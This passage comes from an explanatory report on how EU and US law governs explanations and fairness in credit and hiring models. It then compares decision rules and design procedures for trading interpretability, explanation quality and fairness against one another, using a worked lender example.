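European and American rules on lending and hiring forbid several designs, including some that would narrow the gap between groups. A lender can drop these before weighing its other options. Most of the rules require truthful reasons or equal treatment, and none requires a model that people can read.

### What a European lender must explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation that makes such decisions must tell people that it does, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences.

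The GDPR allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan, only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, a refused applicant can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Having a loan officer sign off doesn't necessarily free the lender from these duties. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

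Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and disclosed a score that showed very good credit standing.

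The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data the system used. A lender couldn't comply by printing out its 250 trees, because neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It also couldn't refuse because the trees are too complicated to explain. A counterfactual might be enough, since the court suggested that national judges could accept an account of how different data would have changed the result.

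If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied people access in such cases.

Applicants may still be unable to check what they are told. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the customer should get the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice did not adopt this recommendation. An explanation has to be true, but checking it may therefore fall to regulators and courts.

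### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. In lending, this helps loan officers rather than applicants. The article doesn't require officers to understand how the model works, so a black box with good instructions and explanations might comply.

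Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the lender or employer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This right also applies to decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not cover.

The two articles have different start dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment and employment. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the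 duties of suppliers and users. These sections will apply to lending and hiring systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2, 2028.

Article 13 is in Section 2, so it is postponed. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and the Omnibus changed neither the article nor that chapter's start date, so it applies from the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. But many lenders may not have to comply with it yet. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were in service before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless their design changes significantly after that date. Which date this means is open to dispute, because another section of Chapter III has applied since August 2025. If it means December 2, 2027, a private lender that already uses its model has no duty under Article 86 until it significantly changes the model's design.

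The Act's fairness provisions mostly concern process. From December 2027, Article 10 will require suppliers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias and take steps to prevent and reduce it. Teodorescu and colleagues criticise the Act for not specifying any measure of fairness. A supplier could therefore do the required checks and still sell a model with a 10-point opportunity gap.

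The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only when no other data would work, and they must delete the data afterwards. They also may not share it with other parties, which could make outside audits harder. The article explicitly imposes no duty to look for bias on lenders and employers that only use a system.

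### Equal treatment in Europe

Limits on unfair outcomes come mainly from older equality law. EU directives forbid lenders to treat people worse because of their race or sex. For employers, the ban also covers other grounds, such as age and disability. The Taiwanese credit table's two extra points for women would be illegal in the EU even if women defaulted more often. In 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics.

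The directives also forbid indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender could defend a gap in approval rates by showing that its model predicts repayment well, but the defence would be weaker if an equally accurate model produced a smaller gap.

A lower cut-off for a disadvantaged group is hard to defend. EU law allows some positive action, but in Abrahamsson (2000) the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that favoured sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better-qualified ones. An employer that automatically accepts lower scores from women would face the same objection. A fully automated decision with a cut-off that depended on race would usually also break the GDPR, which allows such decisions to use data on race only in narrow circumstances.

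### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for them. The lender can't just tell applicants that they missed the required score. According to the official commentary on the rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "credit use too high" can be a complete reason.

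The commentary allows more than one way to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with all applicants. Since the choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first, two lenders using the same model could lawfully send the same person different letters.

No general federal law gives rejected job applicants a similar right to reasons.

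### What remains of disparate impact

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment is still illegal in lending and hiring. The law on disparate impact in lending changed in 2026.

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to remove it from their rules and enforcement. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, published a final rule that takes effect on July 21, 2026 (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The rule states that ECOA doesn't allow liability for disparate impact, but it leaves the duty to give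 reasons unchanged.

The CFPB argues that ECOA, unlike some other discrimination laws, has no wording that provides for disparate impact, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Courts interpret the statute for themselves, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB.

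Under the new rule, a lender that uses postcodes because they predict repayment does not break ECOA merely by refusing more people in Group D, but it does if it chose postcodes as a stand-in for race. Mondaq's *CFPB Revised Fair Lending Enforcement Framework Under ECOA* explains that lenders can still be liable for neutral policies they intentionally design or apply as proxies. Liability here therefore depends on the lender's motive, which neither the model nor its explanations can reveal.

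Other laws still cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, provides for these claims in its text, so an agency cannot remove them by changing its own rules. For hiring, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission established the "80 percent rule", which Langlade and colleagues cite as a legal counterpart to statistical parity. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. If an employer had the lender's figures, Group D's rate of 30 per cent would be 56 per cent of Group A's 54 per cent, which is below the threshold. The employer could still defend its selection test by showing that the test was job-related and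 necessary.

Some states and cities have gone further:

- Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.
- California's rules on automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to them and require employers to keep related records for four years.
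- New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that recognise disparate impact under state law, in lending as well as employment.
- New York City has enforced a law since July 2023 that requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but there is no pass mark.

### When an honest letter describes an unlawful rule

The lender in the earlier example has cut-offs of 620 for Group A and 600 for Group D, so it refuses a Group A applicant who scored 610. In the United States, the lender must accurately state the principal reasons for the refusal, and the applicant's group was one of them. The refusal letter is therefore incomplete unless it mentions the group, but if the groups differ by race or sex, the lender admits to disparate treatment by mentioning it.

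The problem is in the decision rule, so no wording can solve it. The lender can obey both duties only by using one cut-off for everyone. If it chooses 610, it will approve this applicant but refuse people in Group D who score from 600 to 609. Some of them would have repaid, and the opportunity gap may widen again.

Lenders may once have been able to get round this through special purpose credit programmes, which ECOA allows to offer credit to disadvantaged groups under certain conditions. But the 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026; CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). In 1991, Congress banned adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same objection applies to lotteries with different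 odds for each group and to methods that reverse uncertain decisions according to group.

A safer option is to compare several equally accurate models that ignore group membership and choose the one with the smallest gap. Every applicant then faces the same rule, and the letters can be honest and lawful. This option still carries some legal risk. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), a city discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

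A lender that chooses its model before anyone applies is in a stronger legal position, because no applicant loses a result they already had. But the CFPB's rule weakens one justification the lender could give for searching for a fairer model, that it was trying to avoid liability. American lenders also generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex, except for mortgages and certain self-tests, so they often have to estimate these traits to measure gaps between groups.

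### What the law leaves open

The rules differ in what they require and in whether they set a minimum standard or only a procedure:

| Rule | What it requires | Minimum standard or procedure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Explanation | Minimum standard | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Output that users can interpret | Minimum standard, without a fixed test | From December 2, 2027 for lending and hiring |
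| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | Minimum standard | In force, but may exempt existing systems |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Checks for bias | Procedure | From December 2, 2027 for lending and hiring |
| EU equality directives | Equal treatment, and justification for unequal effects | Minimum standard | In force |
| ECOA, reasons for refusal | Explanation | Minimum standard | In force |
| ECOA, discrimination | Equal treatment | Minimum standard | In force, with disparate impact disputed |
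| Title VII | Equal treatment, and justification for unequal effects | Minimum standard | In force |
| Illinois AI hiring law | No discriminatory effect, and notice of AI use | Minimum standard | In force |
| New York City audit law | Published bias audit | Procedure | In force |

The lender still had to choose between a six-line table with a 10-point opportunity gap and a model of 250 trees with a 2-point gap, which produced 23 misleading letters. The law forbids misleading letters, and the lender can't withhold them because it must give those applicants reasons, so it may use the trees only if it can find the true reasons for all 116 refusals.

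If it can, American lending law, as the CFPB reads it, allows either model. In Europe, the table would be harder to defend, because the trees would have given the lender a smaller gap with no loss of accuracy. The lender could reply that a readable table is a legitimate aim in itself, but it would have to show that this aim justified the wider gap.

The law rarely specifies which measure of fairness to use or how much accuracy to give up for it. It also leaves lenders free to give applicants fuller explanations than it requires.

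## How do different decision rules rank the same designs?

When the law allows several designs, a lender can score each one on each objective and apply a decision rule to the scores. Take four invented designs that are equally accurate, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Design | Interpretability | Explanation quality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring table | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Additive model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
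| Constrained black box | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Older tree model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The additive model has one curve for each feature and adds up the results, so people can see what each feature does but can't easily work out a total by hand. The constrained black box is a boosted model in which a higher income can never count against anyone, and the lender adds post-hoc explanations. An opportunity gap of zero scores 1 for fairness and a gap of 20 points scores 0. The gap is 10 points for the scoring table, 6 for the additive model, 1 for the black box and 8 for the older tree model.

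Four common rules lead to three different designs:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Highest average, with equal weights | Scoring table |
| Highest lowest score (maximin) | Additive model |
| Fairness first, with the other scores only breaking ties | Constrained black box |
| Fairness of at least 0.65, then the highest interpretability | Additive model |

The scores are the same in every row, so the rankings differ only because of the rule. Each rule reflects a judgement about which losses matter and what can make up for them, so choosing one is an ethical decision even when it looks technical.

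### Removing dominated designs

The older tree model scores lower than the additive model on every objective, so it is Pareto-dominated and the lender can drop it. This step assumes only that more of each objective is better and that nothing else matters. The second assumption can be wrong, and the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns against removing dominated options too early if the criteria leave out cost. For example, the lender may already be running the older model and could keep it at almost no cost.

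Screening seldom leaves a single option. In *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, Steinle (2025) applied it to language models scored on qualities such as fairness, privacy and robustness, and it never removed more than half of the models. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that choosing among the remaining options requires implicit weights, an arbitrary tie-break or human judgement.

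A design can pass screening and still be objectionable. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that, under some fairness measures, the undominated rules include ones that select people below a cut-off instead of above it. A lender using such a rule would approve the applicants who are less likely to repay.

### Adding up the scores

To compute a weighted sum, the lender multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, the scoring table gets 0.73, the additive model 0.67 and the black box 0.52. Popoola and Sheppard describe a training method that also gives equal weight to predictive performance, fair outcomes and fair explanations. They add that weights reflect value judgments, which developers should disclose.

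The best defence of a weighted sum is that it counts every objective and makes the lender state openly how much of one it would trade for another. It makes the moral assumption that enough of one objective can make up for any loss of another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, whatever the weights, one system can have a higher weighted average than another and still do worse on a critical measure. In the lender's case, a design with perfect interpretability and explanations but a fairness score of 0 would average 0.67, the same as the additive model. The paper concludes that a weighted average may be used to rank acceptable options, but not to establish which options are acceptable.

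Equal weights are not neutral either, because interpretability and explanation quality overlap and together get two thirds of the weight. If the lender treated them as one objective, as researchers who use the words interchangeably might, fairness would get half the weight and the scoring table would tie with the additive model.

Let *w* be the weight on fairness, with the rest split equally between the other two. The totals are then:

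- Scoring table: 0.85 − 0.35*w*
- Additive model: 0.65 + 0.05*w*
- Constrained black box: 0.30 + 0.65*w*

The scoring table ranks first when *w* is below 0.50, the additive model when *w* is between 0.50 and about 0.58, and the black box above that. Two managers who would set *w* at 0.48 and 0.60 hold similar views, yet one would choose the most readable design and the other the least readable. Nobody can justify a moral weight to the second decimal place, so a total of 0.73 is more precise than the lender's weights justify.

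### Choosing and testing the weights

The usual way to set weights is to ask people how important each objective is. The Government Analysis Function calls this invalid, because people may weight something like safety heavily even when the options hardly differ on it. It recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much the difference between the worst and best available options matters on each criterion. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls this the critical element of the method.

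The lender's managers would therefore ask whether cutting the gap from 10 points to 1 matters more than replacing a model almost nobody can follow with one almost everybody can. Suppose they rate the fairness swing at 100, the interpretability swing at 60 and the explanation swing at 40. Dividing each rating by their sum gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On each criterion, the worst remaining design scores 0 and the best scores 1. The additive model ranks first with a weighted total of 0.54, and the other two get 0.50 each.

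The value managers place on explanation quality may also depend on the interpretability score, because a good explanation matters more when applicants can't read the model. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria stays the same whatever the scores on the others. The Government Analysis Function advises redefining the criteria in such cases.

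Another approach, used by Steinle, is to sample many sets of weights at random and choose the model that wins most often. If every combination of weights were equally likely, the scoring table would win 73 per cent of the time, the black box 19 per cent and the additive model 8 per cent. This is neutral only if all those combinations are equally reasonable, including one that puts 99 per cent of the weight on explanation quality. Steinle lets users skew the sampling towards what they care about, but the result then depends on their judgement again.

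Steinle also found that about half of the undominated language models never came first, even with 100 million sampled weightings, and sees this as a reason to distrust Pareto screening. It could equally be a reason to distrust weighted sums, which can fail to select a good compromise whatever the weights. If the additive model scored 0.64 for fairness instead of 0.70, no set of weights would select it, because either the scoring table or the black box would always have a higher total. The additive model would still be undominated, and its lowest score would still be higher than the lowest score of either alternative.

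A simpler check is whether the winner changes under a few plausible sets of weights. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of robots and similar systems, has 22 weights that nobody has calibrated. It recommends comparing at least three sets of weights and reporting any change in the ranking. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) also varies the scales and the way it combines scores, for example by using a geometric average, which penalises very low scores more heavily. In the lender's case, the scoring table also wins on a geometric average, so the result depends less on how the scores are combined than on the weight given to fairness.

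### Can interpretability have a score?

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow* that averaging assumes the differences between scores are meaningful, which they aren't for ordinal criteria such as interpretability. Most people would agree that the scoring table is easier to follow than the additive model, and the additive model easier than the black box. That supports the order of the scores but not the sizes of the gaps. If the additive model's interpretability score were 0.85 instead of 0.6, the order would be the same, but the additive model would win under equal weights, by 0.75 to 0.73.

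The lender could get a more definite score by measuring the share of loan officers who can correctly predict the model's output. That score would apply only to this task, and the lender would still have to decide whether raising it from 10 to 20 per cent is worth as much as raising it from 80 to 90 per cent.

Fairness has a natural unit, percentage points, but somebody has to choose which gap scores 0. That choice can change the winner without any change to the designs:

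| Gap that scores 0 | Fairness of scoring table | Fairness of additive model | Winner with equal weights | Winner under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 0.75 | 0.85 | Scoring table | Scoring table |
| 20 points | 0.50 | 0.70 | Scoring table | Additive model |
| 10 points | 0 | 0.40 | Tie between the two | Additive model |

Halving the range of the scale doubles the effect of each percentage point, just as doubling the weight would. If a lender sets its weights in a careful workshop but accepts the software's default scales, those defaults determine part of the moral decision.

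The lender could avoid scales by ranking the designs on each objective and averaging the ranks. Without the older tree model, the scoring table ranks first on two objectives and third on fairness, an average of 1.67, and beats the additive model, which ranks second on all three. If the lender puts the older tree model back, the scoring table drops to fourth on fairness and the two tie. With two such tree models, the additive model would win, so the result would depend on designs that nobody should choose.

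Gordienko and colleagues found the same problem in a real comparison of language models by accuracy, speed and length of output. Adding one model to a list of 15 reversed the order of other models near the top in 44 of 57 subjects. Majority voting among the measures avoids this but can produce cycles. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Such cycles occurred in 51 subjects.

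A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow underlies these results. It shows that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports Susan Hurley's reply that a method for combining moral criteria need not handle every conceivable set of rankings, because a criterion, unlike a voter, always ranks the same options the same way. The entry also explains that using numbers instead of rankings avoids Arrow's result only if the numbers are comparable, which for the lender means comparable across objectives.

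Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent ranking when the measures follow certain patterns. The lender's scores follow such a pattern because all three designs lie on a line from most readable to fairest. The scoring table wins by two objectives to one, but only because the lender counts interpretability and explanation quality separately.

### Protecting the lowest score

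Maximin compares designs by their worst score, which is 0.6 for the additive model, 0.5 for the scoring table and 0.1 for the black box. It is sensible for a lender that wants no serious weakness on any objective and can't agree on how to weight the objectives. Its drawback is that it ignores everything except the lowest score, so a design with 0.6 on all three objectives would beat one with 1, 1 and 0.59.

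A related rule measures how far each design falls short of the best available score on each objective, and picks the design whose largest shortfall is smallest. Popoola and Sheppard use a version of it in *MESD* (2026), first searching for undominated models and then selecting one to deploy. The additive model wins again, with a largest shortfall of 0.30, compared with 0.45 for the scoring table and 0.80 for the black box. A design's largest shortfall is also an upper bound on what *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) calls regret, the difference between the weighted total of the chosen option and that of the best one. Whatever weights the lender later settled on, its regret from choosing the additive model would be at most 0.30. The additive model is therefore the safest choice when the weights are unknown, even though it wins least often with random weights.

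Both rules assume that 0.1 of interpretability is comparable with 0.1 of fairness. The usual moral argument for maximin doesn't support that assumption, because it is about how to treat disadvantaged people, not about low scores. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) describes maximin as giving the greatest benefit to those who are worst off. The philosopher John Rawls similarly required inequalities to benefit the least advantaged, in a passage reproduced in *Rawls's Principles of Justice*. If the people worst off are good borrowers in Group D whom the lender wrongly refuses, helping them most might mean choosing the black box, even though it has the lowest score of all.

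### Putting one objective first

Under strict priority, the lender compares designs on its first objective and looks at the next one only if they tie. If fairness comes first, the black box ranks highest. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) uses the same rule to choose between sets of clinical decision rules, so that no improvement on a later criterion can compensate for a loss on an earlier one.

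The moral assumption is that no gain in readability can justify any loss of fairness. The best defence is that some claims should not be traded for other benefits. Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority, allowing limits on them only for the sake of liberty. A lender that gives fairness the same priority can't justify a wider gap between groups each time someone proposes a more convenient model.

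The rule's weakness is that it can require a large loss for a tiny gain, as in the earlier choice between the six-line table and the 250 trees. If the scoring table's gap were only 1.2 points, the lender would still have to choose the black box, with its gap of 1 point, even though the 0.2-point difference might be due to chance. Sanderson and colleagues criticise choosing a dominant principle as a winner-takes-all approach that involves no real evaluation of risks and benefits.

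Strict priority also has trouble with risk, as Huemer (2010) explains in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Suppose the lender's first priority is never to send a misleading reason for a refusal. If any chance of a mistake rules out a letter, the lender can send almost none. If only a certain mistake does, the priority almost never applies. With a threshold between these extremes, small risks can add up. If the lender accepts any letter with less than a 1 per cent chance of being misleading, it can send 116 letters that each carry a 0.9 per cent chance. Each letter passes the test, but if the risks are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is misleading, so sending them all fails it.

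Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, offers a repair that keeps different kinds of value separate and lets people ignore a risk if the bad outcome would be abnormal, not just improbable. On this view, the lender might disregard an error that could happen only if its software malfunctioned, but not errors that its explanation method produces when working normally, however rare they are.

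### Setting a minimum

A lender can require a minimum score and then choose freely among the designs that meet it. A fairness floor of 0.65, or a gap of at most 7 points, excludes the scoring table, which leaves the additive model as the most interpretable option. Using this rule assumes that a loss below the floor is morally different in kind from one above it. The rule suits legal duties and serious wrongs. It limits how much of one value can be traded for another, which a weighted sum does not, and it avoids the extreme sacrifices that strict priority can require.

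This rule's weakness is that the ranking depends on the chosen floor. The scoring table would rank first with a floor of 0.50 or lower, and the black box would rank first with any floor above 0.70. The additive model's gap of 6 points is also an estimate. If the lender tested the model on only 40 good borrowers in Group D, a single different decision would move the gap by 2.5 points and could push the model below the floor.

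*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, combines ten scores into a trust score out of 100, but caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or below. An agent that scores 29.9 for security can therefore get no more than 30 overall, while one that scores 30 avoids the cap if its other two critical scores are also high enough. The cut-off may help catch dangerous agents, but a difference of 0.1 is too small to justify such different treatment on moral grounds. A lender can better defend a floor that is based on something outside the comparison, such as a legal threshold or evidence about when a gap starts to harm people, and that is set before the lender sees which designs pass.

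### Rules that report when they cannot decide

Most of these rules nearly always produce a winner, even when the reasons for choosing it are weak. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose an AI decision rule that can report that it has no answer. Developers rank ethical requirements by priority, each of which an action either meets or violates, and mark some as strict. The program rejects an action that violates a strict requirement if an alternative violates none. Otherwise, it compares actions by their number of violations at the highest priority level where those numbers differ. In one example, a false statement that protects someone's life beats a true one that endangers it because life ranks above truthfulness, though the program still records the lie as a violation.

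If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports that the requirements don't determine which to choose. A person can then decide, or developers can add a requirement. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-break would give a false impression of ethical certainty.

A lender could start by requiring a gap of at most 7 points and an explanation score of at least 0.5. The scoring table fails the first requirement, while the additive model and the black box meet both, so the program would report a tie between them. If the lender also required an interpretability score of at least 0.5, the additive model would rank first.

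The program can report a tie here only because it treats each requirement as met or not met. If it used the full scores and gave fairness strict priority, 0.95 would beat 0.70. The tie shows the lender that the choice is uncertain, but it ignores differences of degree, and the cut-offs are as open to dispute as any other floor. Drechsler and Plump accept that a complete order of priorities may be too rigid, and suggest that partial orders or priorities that change with the context may be needed. They also stress that the guarantee depends on how each action is described. If someone wrongly records a misleading letter as accurate, the program will make the wrong choice even if its reasoning is valid.

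In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) leave even more of the decision to people. They give weights only to facts about the situation, not to ethical principles. Their program works out the possible solutions to a conflict and how strong a violation each one requires, and the user can set a limit on the violations they will accept. The lender would see that it must accept a 10-point gap if it uses the scoring table, or a model that few people can follow if it uses the black box, and would then have to say which it is prepared to defend.

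## What procedure should a design team follow?

Before a lender can apply a decision rule, someone has to choose the designs, the measures and the people who will decide. These choices can determine the result. For example, a lender that never builds a nine-line scoring table can't pick one, whatever rule it uses. Several researchers have therefore proposed procedures that cover the whole design process.

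### From principles to tensions

Many organisations start with a list of principles. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) argues that such lists are useful but too general to guide decisions. Almost everyone can agree that AI should benefit humanity, because agreeing commits them to very little. People who endorse fairness may mean incompatible things by it, and principles conflict once a team applies them.

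Whittlestone and colleagues warn that a list of principles can make a debate look settled before anyone has had it. They cite a UK House of Lords committee, which said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This requirement could rule out a system that diagnoses illness more accurately than doctors, even if all its users thought the accuracy was worth the loss of explanation.

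They recommend looking for tensions instead, meaning cases where getting one valuable thing seems to require giving up another. To find them, a team has to think about a particular system, acknowledge that people rank values differently and notice what it doesn't know. The team may also discover that it can have more of both things.

Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another, from tensions that exist only because of current technology or social arrangements. A strict trade-off forces a choice, which they think requires extensive public engagement as well as cost-benefit analysis, because numbers can hide value judgements. For other tensions, a team can postpone the system and look for a better design, or accept a compromise now and keep looking.

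A lender needs to know whether the conflict it faces can be avoided. If groups repay at different rates, some measures of fairness provably conflict, and trying other tables won't change that. But if the conflict is between keeping the table short and keeping the opportunity gap small, trying other tables may remove it.

### Five approaches to a trade-off

Sanderson and colleagues compare five ways for a team to handle a tension. The quickest is winner-takes-all, where the team lets one objective dominate. It might choose the objective that is cheapest to achieve, the one its regulator checks or the one its users prefer. This takes little effort but ignores the other objectives.

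A team can also start with a failure it wants to prevent. It estimates how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do, considers which principles it could partly infringe to reduce the risk, and adds safeguards to limit the harm from doing so. For example, a bank might use face images to keep impostors out of customers' accounts, then add security measures to protect the images. A lender worried about refusing good borrowers in Group D might accept a less readable model and offer a better appeal process.

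This approach suits the particular system, but the team may overlook a failure or misjudge its likelihood. The safeguards may also be inadequate, since an appeal process doesn't make a model of 250 decision trees readable. Sanderson and colleagues add that the approach introduces ethics late in design, when it can become an add-on.

At an earlier stage, teams can use a method from requirements engineering, the branch of software development that defines what a system must do. The team draws a diagram that links each possible component to the objectives it would help or harm. In an example about voice login at a bank, a neural network improves accuracy by 5 per cent over an older kind of model but is harder to explain. Adding face images improves accuracy by 10 per cent but reduces privacy. The diagram lets the team compare many designs before building one, though it can become very complicated.

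The links in such a diagram also need evidence. Sothilingam, Pant and Yu, in *Managing Trade-offs in the Nested Iterative Cycles of Responsible AI*, drew a diagram for a model that predicts which patients will die within a year. In it, interpretability increases tolerance to outliers, which makes predictions less fair across groups. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure either effect. Experiments on simple models have found that simplicity harms fairness in some cases but not others, so a lender should test the link on its own data before relying on it.

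*Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023) recommends replacing vague goals such as "as accurate as possible" with agreed levels. To set them, a team asks what kinds of wrong prediction can occur, how often they would be acceptable, to whom, and with what consequences. The team should also study the setting where people will use the system. Google's highly accurate model for detecting diabetic eye disease did worse in Thai hospitals than in the laboratory because about 20 per cent of the hospital images were below the quality it needed.

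A team can also rank its designs by a weighted score, but this has the problems with weights and scales described earlier. Sanderson and colleagues add that some qualities, such as how egalitarian a design is, are hard to express as a number.

The last approach, principlism, comes from medical ethics. A team turns each broad principle into more specific rules, such as a ban on using ethnicity or gender to decide who gets a resource. If the principles still conflict, the team balances them, subject to six conditions.

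Sanderson and colleagues think that no single approach suits every organisation, and propose a three-part framework. A team identifies possible tensions at the start, sets priorities or weights using one or more of the five approaches, and justifies its decision in writing. Setting the priorities is the hardest part, and the framework leaves the choice of method open. Two lenders could follow it carefully and choose opposite designs, but each would have a written argument that others could challenge.

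### Six conditions for overriding an objective

Suppose the lender wants to replace its six-line table, which has an opportunity gap of 10 points, with an equally accurate additive model that has a gap of 6. Applicants could no longer easily work out their own scores. The six conditions that Sanderson and colleagues take from principlism would apply as follows:

| Condition | What the lender would have to show |
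|---|---|
| The objective given priority has the stronger justification | Refusing good borrowers in Group D does more harm than making scores harder to calculate |
| The change has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose | The gap also shrinks for applicants whose records the lender did not use to build the model |
| No alternative is morally preferable | No other readable table would reduce the gap enough |
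| The infringement is as small as possible | A model that is easier to follow would not achieve the same purpose |
| The team minimises the harmful effects | Applicants get an online calculator and accurate letters |
| The team treats everyone affected impartially | The same rule applies to all, and letters are equally accurate for both groups |

The third condition alone may defeat the proposal. If the lender searches and finds a nine-line table with a gap of 7 points, it has to explain why narrowing the gap by one more point is worth making scores much harder to calculate.

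The fourth condition depends on how the lender describes its purpose. If it wants a smaller gap than the 8 points its loan officers produced without a model, the nine-line table is enough. If it wants the smallest possible gap, even the additive model is not enough, and the lender would need the constrained black box, which has a 1-point gap. The lender could justify any of the three designs by rewording its purpose after seeing the results, so it should write the purpose down before testing them.

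Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions leave a lot to developers' judgement. One team might try to maximise total benefit while another tries to help the people who are worst off. Sanderson and colleagues also note that AI development lacks the common goals, long professional history and accountability that support principlism in medicine.

### Separating fixed limits from negotiable values

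*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) separates "hard" ethics from "soft" ethics. Hard ethics covers non-negotiable constraints, such as safety requirements. Soft ethics covers values such as autonomy, privacy and fairness, which a team may interpret in context and trade off within limits.

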